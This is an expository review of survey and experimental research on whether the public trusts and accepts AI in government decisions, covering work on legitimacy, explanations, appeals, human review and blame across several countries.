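People in this sample probably did trust chatbots more than politicians, since the gap was over 20 points even on the lower figure. But politicians seem easy to beat, since only 9% of Britons trust them to tell the truth. Chatbots also ranked above civil servants and faith leaders, but below family doctors and public research institutions. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) called the comparison with politicians "apples-to-oranges", because people increasingly use chatbots as companions and therapists, and few have that kind of relationship with a member of parliament.

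The participants came from Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies (Banks, 2025, *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*), so they were not a random sample of the world's population. Prolific set quotas by region, so that if 8.5% of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the sample comes from there. In regions where it had few participants, it accepted people from any country in the region on a first-come, first-served basis. All participants then joined a 30-minute online session in one of seven languages.

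Quotas that give each region its proper weight don't make people who do paid online studies typical of their neighbours. According to Banks, about half of the participants in the early rounds chose to use AI every day, and 71% said it had already made their lives better. By contrast, *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) reports that about 12% of respondents in recent World Values Survey data from 24 countries had never heard of AI. Such people are unlikely to join an online discussion about chatbots.

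The British, Japanese and German surveys also used online panels, and Pickering and colleagues note that their respondents may be more comfortable with technology than the general public. Online recruitment therefore can't explain why those surveys found so little support. If anything, including Britons who don't use the internet would lower the averages further.

### Trusting the chatbot but not its maker

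Over the year, 55% of the Collective Intelligence Project's participants trusted AI chatbots, but about 34% trusted AI companies. A gap appeared in three separate survey rounds of about 1,000 people each, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap between trust in chatbots and trust in AI companies. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, participants rated chatbots on whether they act in participants' "best interests" and companies on whether they "do what is right". Someone could think a company serves its customers well but treats its workers, or the rest of the public, badly. People also know chatbots from using them, but know the companies mostly from the news. To measure the gap properly, researchers would have to ask the same question about both.

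If most of the gap is real, trust in chatbots is a poor guide to how people would react to a government that relied on one. A person who asks a chatbot about her back pain may not think about who owns it. She would have good reason to think about that if the same company's model decided her disability claim, especially once newspapers began to report on the contract. The stealth-democracy theory predicts that support would then fall.

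### Two routes to support

People might support AI in government because they trust their institutions to be competent and keep it under control, or because they are disgusted with those institutions and think a machine would be fairer or less corrupt than the people now in charge. Flanders and Nungsari call the first route stewardship and the second substitution. Greater trust in government should therefore increase support through stewardship and reduce it through substitution.

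Flanders and Nungsari analysed World Values Survey data from 40,960 people, who were asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Of those who gave an opinion, 57% said it was good, but they made up only 47% of the whole sample. Believing that science and technology make the world better was by far the best predictor of people's answers.

The results for trust in institutions were mixed. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position. The group most favourable to AI, at 62%, had relatively little confidence in institutions, as the substitution route would predict. But within that group, people with more confidence in institutions were more favourable to AI, as the stewardship route would predict. Flanders and Nungsari conclude that their data can't identify either route, because nobody asked respondents whether they wanted AI to replace an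 institution.

In April 2023, Israel's new right-wing government was trying to weaken the courts and large protests had begun. In these conditions, people might favour AI as a substitute for a government they distrusted. Gur and colleagues (2024) surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis online that month for *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*. People on the centre and left were much more hostile to the government than those on the right, and they were also more favourable to using AI in government decisions.

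Dislike of the government may not explain why centre-left respondents wanted AI, because they also had more favourable attitudes to technology in general. When Gur and colleagues tested what predicted support within this group, feeling powerless was a significant factor, but feelings about the government were not. People with the strongest sense that they could influence political decisions were about 0.4 points less favourable to AI, on a six-point scale, than those with the weakest. However, the analysis included 29 possible predictors, so one or two would pass the usual test of significance by chance. A survey under an unpopular left-wing government would help separate ideology from dislike of whoever is in power, and randomised studies of partisanship can do so more directly.

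The British and Japanese surveys suggest that the route depends on what the AI does. Trust in government ran from 1 to 7, and the regression results show how much more support went with the highest level of trust than with the lowest, after allowing for age, sex, education and other attitudes:

| Use of AI | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Simple administrative tasks | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Helping members of parliament | +0.6 | +0.5 |
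| Taking decisions for politicians | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.3 |

In Britain, people who trusted the government were more likely to support AI as an assistant, but hardly more likely to support it as a replacement. This may be because they trust the government to use AI well and see no reason to replace it. But so few Britons supported replacement that there was little variation for trust to explain. In König's German data, by contrast, people who were less satisfied with democracy were slightly more favourable to AI taking politicians' decisions. Japan doesn't fit either pattern, because trust there was associated with support even for replacement.

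All of these effects are small, and disgust with politicians seems a weak source of support for AI government. König concluded that people are very unlikely to call for AI to rescue them if politics gets worse. They may want other remedies, such as more chances to take part in politics.

In Germany, people's views on AI replacing politicians depended more on what they wanted from democracy than on how satisfied they were with it. Those who valued open disagreement and the chance to challenge decisions were less favourable to the idea. So were those with populist views, who want politics to carry out a single will of the people. Respondents who were happy to leave governing to politicians were more favourable, much as the stealth-democracy theory would predict. Surprisingly, those who wanted experts in charge were not more favourable. König suggests that they were thinking of human experts.

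### A tool that people can close

Quinnipiac University reported in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more but that their trust in it remained low. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

People can reasonably use a tool they don't trust when its mistakes do little harm. Someone who asks a chatbot how to appeal against a parking fine can check the answer, ask a different chatbot or close the window. If an AI decides the appeal and rejects it, she has to pay even if she disagrees. We can therefore infer little from widespread use of chatbots about how people would react to an AI with authority over them, and only a little more from their trust in chatbots.

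In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, confidence in AI drops as the questions get closer to government. In the fourth round, 58% of respondents trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, but only 38% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives. Even those 38% were judging AI's competence, which on Estlund's view doesn't give anyone the right to rule.

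None of these surveys asked respondents whether they would have to obey an AI. Their answers might not match their trust in AI, just as Americans' views on obeying the Supreme Court don't match its approval ratings. For a comparable question about AI, researchers might describe an AI benefits system that makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers, then ask whether a claimant who thinks it got her case wrong has a duty to accept its final decision. Many people who trust chatbots might say no, and some who distrust AI might say yes because parliament had put the system in charge.

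## Experiments comparing AI with human decision-makers

Surveys can't show whether dissatisfaction with politicians makes people favour AI, because dissatisfied people may also differ from others in age, income or interest in technology. Experiments deal with this problem by randomly assigning participants to conditions that differ in one respect, such as who makes the decision.

### What random assignment adds

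In a vignette experiment, researchers write several versions of a short description and randomly assign each participant to read one. Suppose 1,000 people read about a benefits office, and each is randomly assigned a version with either caseworkers or an AI system. The two groups should then be similar in age, politics and attitudes to technology. If one group rates the office 3.4 out of 5 and the other 3.0, the description almost certainly caused the difference. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.12.

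Experiments can also detect motives that respondents don't recognize in themselves. Few people would admit that they prefer a machine to an official because the official belongs to the wrong party, but comparing two randomly chosen groups can reveal this motive.

Random assignment doesn't make the respondents representative of the population. The experiment also measures the effect of the whole description, so if the AI office is also described as faster, researchers can't tell whether people were reacting to the AI or to the speed.

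### The EU budget and German wind farms

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, built on an experiment that two of them had run in April 2019. In that experiment, 572 members of a German volunteer panel each read about 250 words on the annual budget of the European Union (EU) and saw the same pie chart of spending. In one version EU politicians decided the budget, in another an AI system decided it alone, and in a third the AI proposed it and politicians passed it.

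Respondents then rated the decision on five-point scales. For input legitimacy, they said whether people like them could influence it. For throughput legitimacy, they said whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. The two parts of output legitimacy were whether the budget would achieve its goals and whether respondents accepted and agreed with it. The table shows how far each AI version scored above or below the version in which politicians decided.

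| Measure | AI proposes, politicians pass | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Having a say (input) | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the process (throughput) | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Achieving the goals (output) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Agreement with the decision (output) | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.35 |

The researchers had expected people to rate the AI's results above those of politicians. Participants read that the AI used all available data to deliver optimal results, and the spending was identical in every version. Yet people thought the same budget less likely to achieve its goals, and agreed with it less, when an AI had decided it alone. They were evidently judging the results partly by who produced them, which is a problem for any government that expects good results alone to win public acceptance.

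The AI did worse than the politicians, even though the politicians scored only 1.90 out of 5 on having a say. However, a typical group of Germans might have rated the politicians lower, because 59% of the volunteers had a higher education and better-educated people tend to view the EU more favourably.

When politicians passed the AI's budget, the penalty for using AI disappeared on every measure except having a say. Other experiments would have to establish how much human involvement people need and what kind.

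In the summer of 2022, Lünich and colleagues ran an experiment about a local decision, where to build wind turbines. Their 1,205 respondents matched the German population in age, sex and education. Half read that an AI proposed the sites, using data that included local acceptance of turbines. The other half read that a citizens' council proposed them. In both versions, a regional authority had to approve the proposals.

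In this experiment, the AI version scored 0.23 points lower on having a say, almost the same gap as for the budget, and the other ratings did not detectably differ. This matches the earlier pattern, but no version let the AI decide alone, so the finding that people rate delegation to AI lower on every measure still comes only from the 572 volunteers.

The gap in having a say may also have little to do with AI. The human version included citizens' councils, which German planners don't routinely use, so it offered people more of a say than they usually get. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might be smaller if they had compared the AI with an ordinary planning office.

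The study also tested whether a crisis makes people less particular about who decides, as the historical cases might suggest. Half of the respondents read a quotation from Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, who described energy as a weapon. The quotation made no significant difference to how they rated either process. But Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, so people who didn't see the quotation were probably already worried about energy.

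People's opinions of wind power mattered much more than who chose the sites. Respondents who were one point more favourable to wind power on a five-point scale agreed with the decision about 0.9 points more. The study did not assign these opinions at random, so the link may not be causal, but people who dislike turbines will probably object to the decision whoever makes it.

### More trust in government, less sense of control

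Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, started from principal-agent theory, which deals with what can go wrong when someone (the principal) gives a task to someone else (the agent) who knows more about it. They apply it to governments that delegate to AI and to the citizens those governments serve, and identify three problems:

- **Assessability:** nobody can tell how the AI decides.
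- **Contestability:** people can't effectively challenge its decisions.
- **Dependency:** the government can't take the work back, because the people who knew how to do it have left.

The researchers asked 1,198 British members of an online panel to imagine how their country handled tax returns, welfare claims and bail. For each service, respondents read one of five descriptions, chosen at random. One described humans doing the work, and another described AI doing much of it, with benefits such as speed and consistency. The other three repeated these benefits and added a paragraph about one of the problems with using AI. After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 7 their trust in government and their sense that the country, or they themselves, had lost control over important decisions.

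| Description | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| AI, benefits and poor contestability | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| AI, benefits and poor assessability | 2.7 | 5.4 |

Describing the benefits raised trust by half a point, which fits the idea of performance legitimacy. But the same description lowered people's sense of control by about 0.4 points, although it mentioned no drawbacks. It seems that people can think a government works better while feeling less ownership of it.

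When respondents read about any of the three problems, their trust fell below its level in the human version and their sense of lost control rose by more than a point. Between 66% and 71% of these respondents wanted the government to use less AI. Among those who read only about human officials, 45% wanted the government to use more AI.

Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to use more AI and people notice the problems only later, when it is harder to go back. If they are right, a government that polled people in the first year of a new system would get a misleadingly good result. The experiment didn't follow anyone over time, so it shows how people react when they read about the problems but not whether they will eventually notice them.

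Trust may have risen as much because the imagined humans performed poorly as because AI replaced them. In the human version, judges suffered from fatigue and bias, and a standard welfare claim often took four to six weeks, with delays that caused hardship. With AI, welfare claims took days. Trust rose most for welfare, by about 0.7 points, compared with 0.4 for tax and for bail. It might have risen just as much if a human office had hired enough staff to decide claims in days. One of the two trust questions also asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so a faster service would almost certainly raise the score.

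The three problem paragraphs described serious failures, not just risks. In the tax version about contestability, an "anonymous machine" made the important decisions while officials approved them without review. Respondents then had to say whether "anonymous forces beyond my control" made decisions that affected their lives. Some may have been repeating what they had just read.

No participants read about human officials with the same faults, such as a secretive contractor whose refusals are almost impossible to appeal. The experiment therefore shows that opaque, unchallengeable or irreversible decisions reduce trust in a government, but not that people mind them more when a machine is responsible. The best evidence that AI itself reduces the sense of control comes from the version that mentioned only benefits. Even in that version, the effect was smallest for welfare, at 0.2 points, and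 fell just short of statistical significance.

Faster payments may also have offset some of the faults. For welfare claims, trust fell significantly below the human level only when nobody could tell how the AI decided. In the other two versions with faults, the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

### The other party's central banker

Wuttke and colleagues compared AI with unnamed officials who had no party affiliation. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *Ad Machina*, instead used a real official and varied what they told people about him. In the summer of 2024, they asked about 2,500 Americans whether they would support letting AI set the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Donald Trump had appointed Jerome Powell, the Fed chair at the time, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully describe him to a Republican as either Trump's choice or Biden's.

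Respondents supported AI more when they learned that the other party's president had appointed Powell than when they learned that their own party's president had. *Ad Machina*, a conference version of the research by DiGiuseppe, Rommel and Kern, put the increase at 35% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the answers followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle to about the 64th percentile. The effect is modest, but large for a single fact about who appointed an official.

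The 2025 version reports a complier average causal effect of "over 45%". This statistic deals with the fact that telling people something doesn't always change their minds. Some respondents already thought of Powell as the other party's man, and some will have ignored the message. Compliers are the people who see him that way if the researchers tell them so, but not otherwise. To estimate the effect on compliers alone, researchers divide one difference between the groups by another:

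*effect on compliers = difference in average support for AI ÷ difference in the share who see Powell as the other party's appointee*

Suppose the message raises support for AI by 6 percentage points across the whole group, and raises the share who see Powell as the other party's appointee from 30% to 70%. If only the 40% whose view of Powell changed also changed their view of AI, support among them must have risen by 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 points.

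The calculation assumes that the message affects support for AI only by changing how people see Powell, which may not be quite true. A Republican who already knew that Biden had reappointed Powell might still be annoyed by the reminder and answer differently. The formula would then count her reaction as part of the effect on the compliers and exaggerate that effect.

The 45% is probably either a relative increase in support, for example from 20% to 29%, or a share of a standard deviation, which would make it somewhat larger than the conference version's figure. It is not the share of Americans who want AI to set interest rates, and it is unlikely to be a rise of 45 percentage points, which would be hard to reconcile with the conference version's more modest figure. Under either of the likely readings, partisanship substantially affects support for AI, but most people could still oppose it.

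Loyalty may explain some of the effect too. DiGiuseppe and colleagues compared the other party's appointee with one from the respondent's own party, so support for AI could differ because people dislike the other party's appointee, want to keep their own, or both. Still, the experiment is much better evidence than the Israeli survey, in which opponents of the government also liked technology more.

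The result also suggests that Americans don't see the Fed as above politics. Marquette's poll found that most want it to be independent, but if they thought it already was, it shouldn't matter to them which president appointed its chair.

This support would be an unreliable basis for lasting change. The people most eager to replace a chair with AI belong to the party that didn't appoint the chair, so they usually lack the power to do it. They might gain that power by winning an election while the chair their opponents appointed is still in office. But the other party would then have reason to bring back a human as soon as it could appoint one.

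### Police officers and cameras

Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, examined the role of race, as DiGiuseppe and colleagues did with party. They started from the theory of representative bureaucracy, which holds that people view public services more favourably when the officials share their background. If so, people should be more willing to let automated systems replace officials from a different background.

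Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée* summarises a December 2019 experiment in which 116 Black and 278 white Americans read a made-up news story about a dangerous junction where the local government could either post a police officer or install a red-light camera. *Humans or Machines*, an early outline of the research, specified that the two options would cost the same so that price would not affect the answers. Half the versions of the story came with a photograph of two Black officers and half with one of two white officers.

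Among Black respondents, 43% preferred the camera when the officers in the photograph were Black, and 59% did when the officers were white. On a measure that also took account of fairness, the figures were 45% and 69%. The photographs made no significant difference to white respondents.

These percentages come from few people. If random assignment split the Black respondents evenly, about 58 saw each photograph, and the gap between two photographs has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The 24-point gap is therefore better evidence than the 16-point one, though Université Laval describes the smaller gap as statistically significant too. The respondents were also paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, not a random sample of Americans.

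Cameras may appeal to people largely because they can't search anyone. Among Black respondents who saw white officers, 36% ranked the likelihood of a search among the two most important factors in judging whether policing was fair, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers. *Black and Blue* (2023) offers similar evidence from an experiment in which people chose how fast to drive. The expected cost of a ticket could not explain why Black and white participants chose different speeds. Black participants may have expected an encounter with the police to be worse for them in other ways. If so, this difference was largest where the police force did not represent the population.

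Advocates of cameras can use this concern. According to Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases if Used as a Tool*, 57% of people supported cameras after reading a plain description of how they would work, and 71% did when the description said the aim was to reduce racial bias and contact with the police. The second description did not turn white people or conservatives against the cameras. Cameras have still lost real votes, in which opponents also make their case.

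A red-light camera applies one simple rule, so these results may not extend to AI that uses judgement. In an experiment published in 2023, members of racial minorities preferred minority officials to AI, but had no clear preference between AI and officials from outside their group. People therefore seem to lose their usual preference for a human over AI when the official doesn't represent them, but they don't necessarily come to prefer the AI.

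### Which incumbents make AI attractive

Support for a machine depends partly on the person it would replace. People's answers changed with the party and race of the human decision-maker, even though the machine stayed the same. A figure for public support for AI central bankers or automated policing is therefore incomplete without a description of the human alternative. If a police force recruited more Black officers, Black residents might become less supportive of cameras, even if the cameras worked as well as before.

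People don't necessarily prefer AI to a human decision-maker who is unpopular or remote. Respondents in the budget experiment thought they had almost no say over EU politicians, but still preferred them to an AI that decided alone. This may be because nothing in the experiment suggested that the politicians were biased against respondents. In the other experiments, a Republican could suspect Biden's appointee of helping Democrats, and a Black driver could suspect a white officer of singling him out. This explanation is only an inference from experiments on different topics in different countries, but it fits the historical cases.

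It would also explain why people can support AI without thinking highly of it. Those who fear a biased official may accept a machine simply because they expect it to have no bias for or against them.

### Imaginary decisions

No respondent in these experiments stood to lose a benefit, go to jail or pay a higher mortgage because of their answers. People who think about a service in general may care most about speed and cost, while someone whose claim the system has just refused will care more about how to challenge the decision. In a real case, the sense of lost control that Wuttke and colleagues measured might be much stronger, or it might disappear if the payment arrived on time.

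The descriptions were also short, so respondents had to imagine most details of the AI for themselves. The budget text didn't specify the criteria the AI would use to judge a budget optimal. The British descriptions presented AI as quicker or more consistent, but gave no error rates and cited no independent test. So these experiments don't show how people would respond to convincing evidence that an AI decides better than the incumbent. People probably also imagine AI differently now. In April 2019 hardly anyone had talked to a capable chatbot, and respondents who refused to let an AI set the EU budget may have pictured something much cruder than the systems of 2026.

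Respondents also gave their opinions within minutes of reading about the system, before they could get used to it or hear about it from a newspaper, a trade union or a neighbour who had a bad experience with it.

Answers that have no consequences can also express something other than a preference. A Republican who says she would rather have AI than Biden's appointee may just be saying what she thinks of Biden. She would have to consider the AI more carefully if her answer could put it in charge of interest rates.

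## Experiments on hearings, explanations and human oversight

If people judge an authority largely by how it treats them, as Tyler thought, a government could make an AI more acceptable by changing only the procedure around it. Researchers have tested this by describing the same decision with and without a hearing, an explanation, an appeal or a human reviewer. Most of these experiments describe someone who loses, which makes them more useful because winners have little reason to object.

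### A hearing before a machine

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man called John Smith. Depending on the version, John loses a claim for a $2,500 camera refund, is denied bail, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The versions also vary in whether a human or an algorithm decides, whether John gets a hearing, and whether outsiders can follow the decision-maker's reasoning. At the algorithm's hearing, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words, and the algorithm assesses his credibility and emotions.

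On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing raised ratings by about 0.29 points in both experiments, and reasoning that people could follow raised them by about 0.30. The gap was about the same for the refund as for the prison sentence, although the refund depended on a smudge on a lens and the sentence on a moral judgement.

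A hearing and understandable reasoning together are therefore worth about as much as having a human judge. In the bail experiment, an algorithm that offered both scored about the same as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", and it could matter where human officials now decide on paper and give little explanation. But a court could also give people a hearing before a human. The average ratings in the bail experiment show the difference:

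| Who decides on bail | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

People rated an algorithm that held a hearing lower than a human judge who didn't. A hearing did improve the algorithm's rating, though perhaps by less than it improved the human's (0.23 points versus 0.36). That difference could be chance, but the first experiment found a larger one in the same direction, and the two combined are on the edge of statistical significance.

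The researchers asked respondents what else they thought of the decision-maker to find out why the algorithm scored lower. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness for 27%, doubts about whether it understood John's perspective for 12%, and doubts about whether he had a chance to speak for only 2%. If these figures are right, proof of accuracy would improve people's opinion of an AI judge more than a sympathetic manner would. But the figures may be misleading, because someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may mark it down on every question. Respondents had also just read that the algorithm was highly accurate and still rated it below the human, so an official assurance of accuracy may not be enough.

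### Explanations

Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* distinguishes two meanings of algorithmic transparency: accessibility, which lets outsiders inspect the algorithm, and explainability, which lets the agency give reasons for its decisions. In its experiments, which involved a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud, explanations increased trust. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the research in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Explanations again increased trust, but so did accessibility, which had little effect in the original.

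Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, tested three kinds of public decision on 4,250 people and found that giving reasons made a decision seem fairer, whether a person or a machine had made it.

The quality of an explanation may matter little. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* that any form of explanation increased people's trust in a police system's recommendations. They suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, regardless of what the explanation contains.

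This is more convenient for an agency than for a claimant. Suppose a letter tells the woman with the back injury that her claim scored 42 and she needed 50. The letter may reassure her, but it won't help her discover that the system misread her doctor's report. *Beyond transparency* argues that publishing how a system works and telling people what would have changed their result, two popular remedies meant to empower people, can leave them dependent on experts and officials. To get a wrong decision changed, the claimant needs someone who will look at her case again.

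### Appeals, accuracy and cost

An agency with a limited budget has to choose between a more accurate system, an appeals office and more caseworkers. A conjoint experiment can compare such features. Respondents choose between two options that differ in several features, each set at random. Over thousands of choices the other features average out, so the researchers can estimate how much more often people choose an option because it includes, say, a right of appeal.

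Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran an experiment with 2,143 members of a British online panel in December 2019. Respondents chose between two decision systems five times for work visas and five times for parking permits. For example, one system might be 99% accurate, cost £10 per application and allow no appeal, while the other might be 80% accurate, cost £100 and allow one. Half of the respondents read that parking permits depended on location, which left officials little discretion, and the other half read that permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot. The table shows, in percentage points, how each change to a system affected the chance that people would choose it.

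| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Appeal becomes possible | +9 | +11 | +12 |
| Information about the algorithm becomes available | +3 | +5 | +3 |
| Official's share of the decision rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy, cost and appeals mattered far more than the official's share of the decision. For parking, the effect of that share was not statistically significant at the conventional level. Horvath and colleagues had also expected people to forgive an inaccurate or expensive system if officials had a larger share of the decision, but found little sign of this.

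The wording may have hidden how much respondents value human involvement, though. Even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, the description said that an administrator processed the application, so respondents could never choose or reject a system with no human in it.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, did include such a system, and got a very different result. They asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would prefer to be judged by. Giving a human the final decision, instead of letting the AI decide alone, made people 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system, about the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30% to 10%. A right of appeal to a human added 16 points, an explanation and the option of a human evaluation from the start added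 13 each, and an independent audit for bias added 7.

Wang and colleagues also tested why people want an appeal. Participants valued one about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30%. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher error rate. They did pay attention to error rates, which had a large effect on their choices, so they seem to value an appeal partly for its own sake, as Tyler's theory predicts. But Wang and colleagues didn't tell them how often appeals succeeded, and a system that wrongly rejects 10% still leaves plenty of mistakes to correct. A version with an error rate near zero would be a stronger test.

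In the visa experiment, increasing accuracy from 80% to 90% raised support by 8 points, and removing the option to appeal lowered it by 9. By these figures, an agency that replaced its caseworkers with a more accurate AI and closed its appeals office to save money would gain some support for the accuracy and lose some for the closure.

### What a human signature adds

Other results on human oversight also conflict. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and Balayn studied how explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a loan decision affect perceptions of fairness. The chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but they found no evidence that human oversight did, as *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) points out.

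One possible explanation is that people care much more about whether a human makes the final decision than about how much work that human does. The EU budget experiment fits this explanation, since most of the penalty for using AI disappeared when politicians passed the AI's proposal. The difference between the visa and hiring experiments also fits it.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly in two experiments with 7,651 participants. A human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation decided on bail, a sentence or an arbitration claim. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, which describes an earlier presentation of the research, some participants read that the human's review was thorough and others that it was brief. Adding a reviewer closed the human–AI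 fairness gap even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

A human signature can make an AI system more acceptable without making it safer, which the researchers call "human-washing". Reviewers in a hurry may catch very few errors. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes an experiment in which people had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates, roughly the pace of real screeners. They followed biased AI recommendations up to 90% of the time. An office that worked this way would choose nearly the same candidates as the AI alone, but applicants might think it as fair as a human panel.

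Defenders of light review could reply that nobody deceived the participants in the court experiments. Those in the brief-review version read that the review was brief and still considered the procedure fair. Perhaps they wanted someone to be answerable for the decision, which a reviewer can be without catching many errors. Or they may have assumed that an experienced judge would quickly spot a serious mistake. Fairness ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers could test them by telling some participants that the reviewer caught only 3 of every 100 mistakes. If ratings stayed high, people would seem to want someone answerable, and if ratings dropped, people had wanted the reviewer to catch errors and thought that would happen.

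A government could run a similar test on its own staff by putting drafts with known errors into the caseworkers' queue and publishing how many they sent back. Counting how often caseworkers overrule the AI would be less informative, because a low figure could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them.

### Who gets the blame

If people want a human to answer for a decision, it matters whether they still hold that human responsible when a machine gave the advice. Some legal scholars fear that judges can blame an algorithm for a mistake if they follow its advice, but take a serious risk if they reject it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this with a story about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then causes another accident and kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides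 alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both recommend either probation or prison, and the judge follows or rejects the advice.

In two samples totaling 2,765 Americans, respondents blamed a judge who followed an algorithm's advice more than one who decided alone, by about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 10. They blamed a judge who rejected the advice about 0.5 points more than one who decided alone. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect. These small increases did not appear in a third sample, so the safest conclusion is that advice from an algorithm makes little difference to how much the public blames a judge.

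In the third sample, people who trusted experts tended to blame the judge more for rejecting the algorithm's advice. People who thought the judge had given up the duty to judge independently blamed the judge more for following it.

This is fairly good news for supporters of human oversight, because the public still holds the person who signs the decision responsible. But officials may not expect this. Ozer and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky bail decisions, in which a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Its author thinks the judges expected people to put some of the blame on the recommendation. Blame can also be unfair. The judge in the experiment was free to decide either way, but a caseworker with two minutes per file has much less control over the result and might be blamed anyway.

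### People who lose a vote

In all these experiments people judged a decision about someone else, or a system that had not yet judged them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) studied losers' consent, the willingness of people who lose a decision to accept it as binding. Its 181 American participants came closer to the experience of losing, because they voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and the result always went against them.

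The AI in this experiment helped to run the procedure but made no decisions. Some participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. Others saw a chart of how much other participants supported each proposal, which an AI had estimated from those participants' interviews, and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. The remaining participants had both or neither.

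Seeing the chart increased trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 76th percentile. It increased willingness to comply by only about half as much, and that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not significantly increase their trust. Among people who had been interviewed, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so took losing harder.

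This result is some evidence against the view that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily when they have had a say. An agency that lets claimants talk to a chatbot for an hour and then refuses their claims might make some of them angrier. But each group had only 42 to 48 people, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The experiment also raises another form of the human-washing problem. The votes were simulated, and the researchers chose which profiles to show so that most people appeared to disagree with the participant. The chart that increased trust therefore misrepresented opinion. The researchers had good reasons for this, since they wanted every participant to lose, but a dishonest government could use the same method. Some participants were suspicious, and several of those interviewed afterwards wanted to know how the AI worked or who had voted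 which way.

### Arbitration by agreement

Commercial arbitration is a real test because the parties have money at stake and the result binds them, with courts rarely overturning an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit arbitration provider, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. The AI analyses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing it.

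The AI arbitrator drafts decisions that a human signs, so its success would not show that companies accept a machine that decides alone. Companies that agree to use it do show consent through their actions, which is the evidence Beetham looks for, but they may agree mainly because it is quick and cheap. A builder who is owed $50,000 might accept a less careful decision to get it this month instead of next year.

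How losing companies behave afterwards would be more informative than how many companies sign up. Researchers could track whether losers pay promptly or challenge the award, and whether they agree to the AI again in their next contract or insist on a human. They could then compare them with losers in similar disputes before human arbitrators. But companies that distrust AI would not have signed up, so the results would probably overstate how well AI arbitration would work if it were compulsory.

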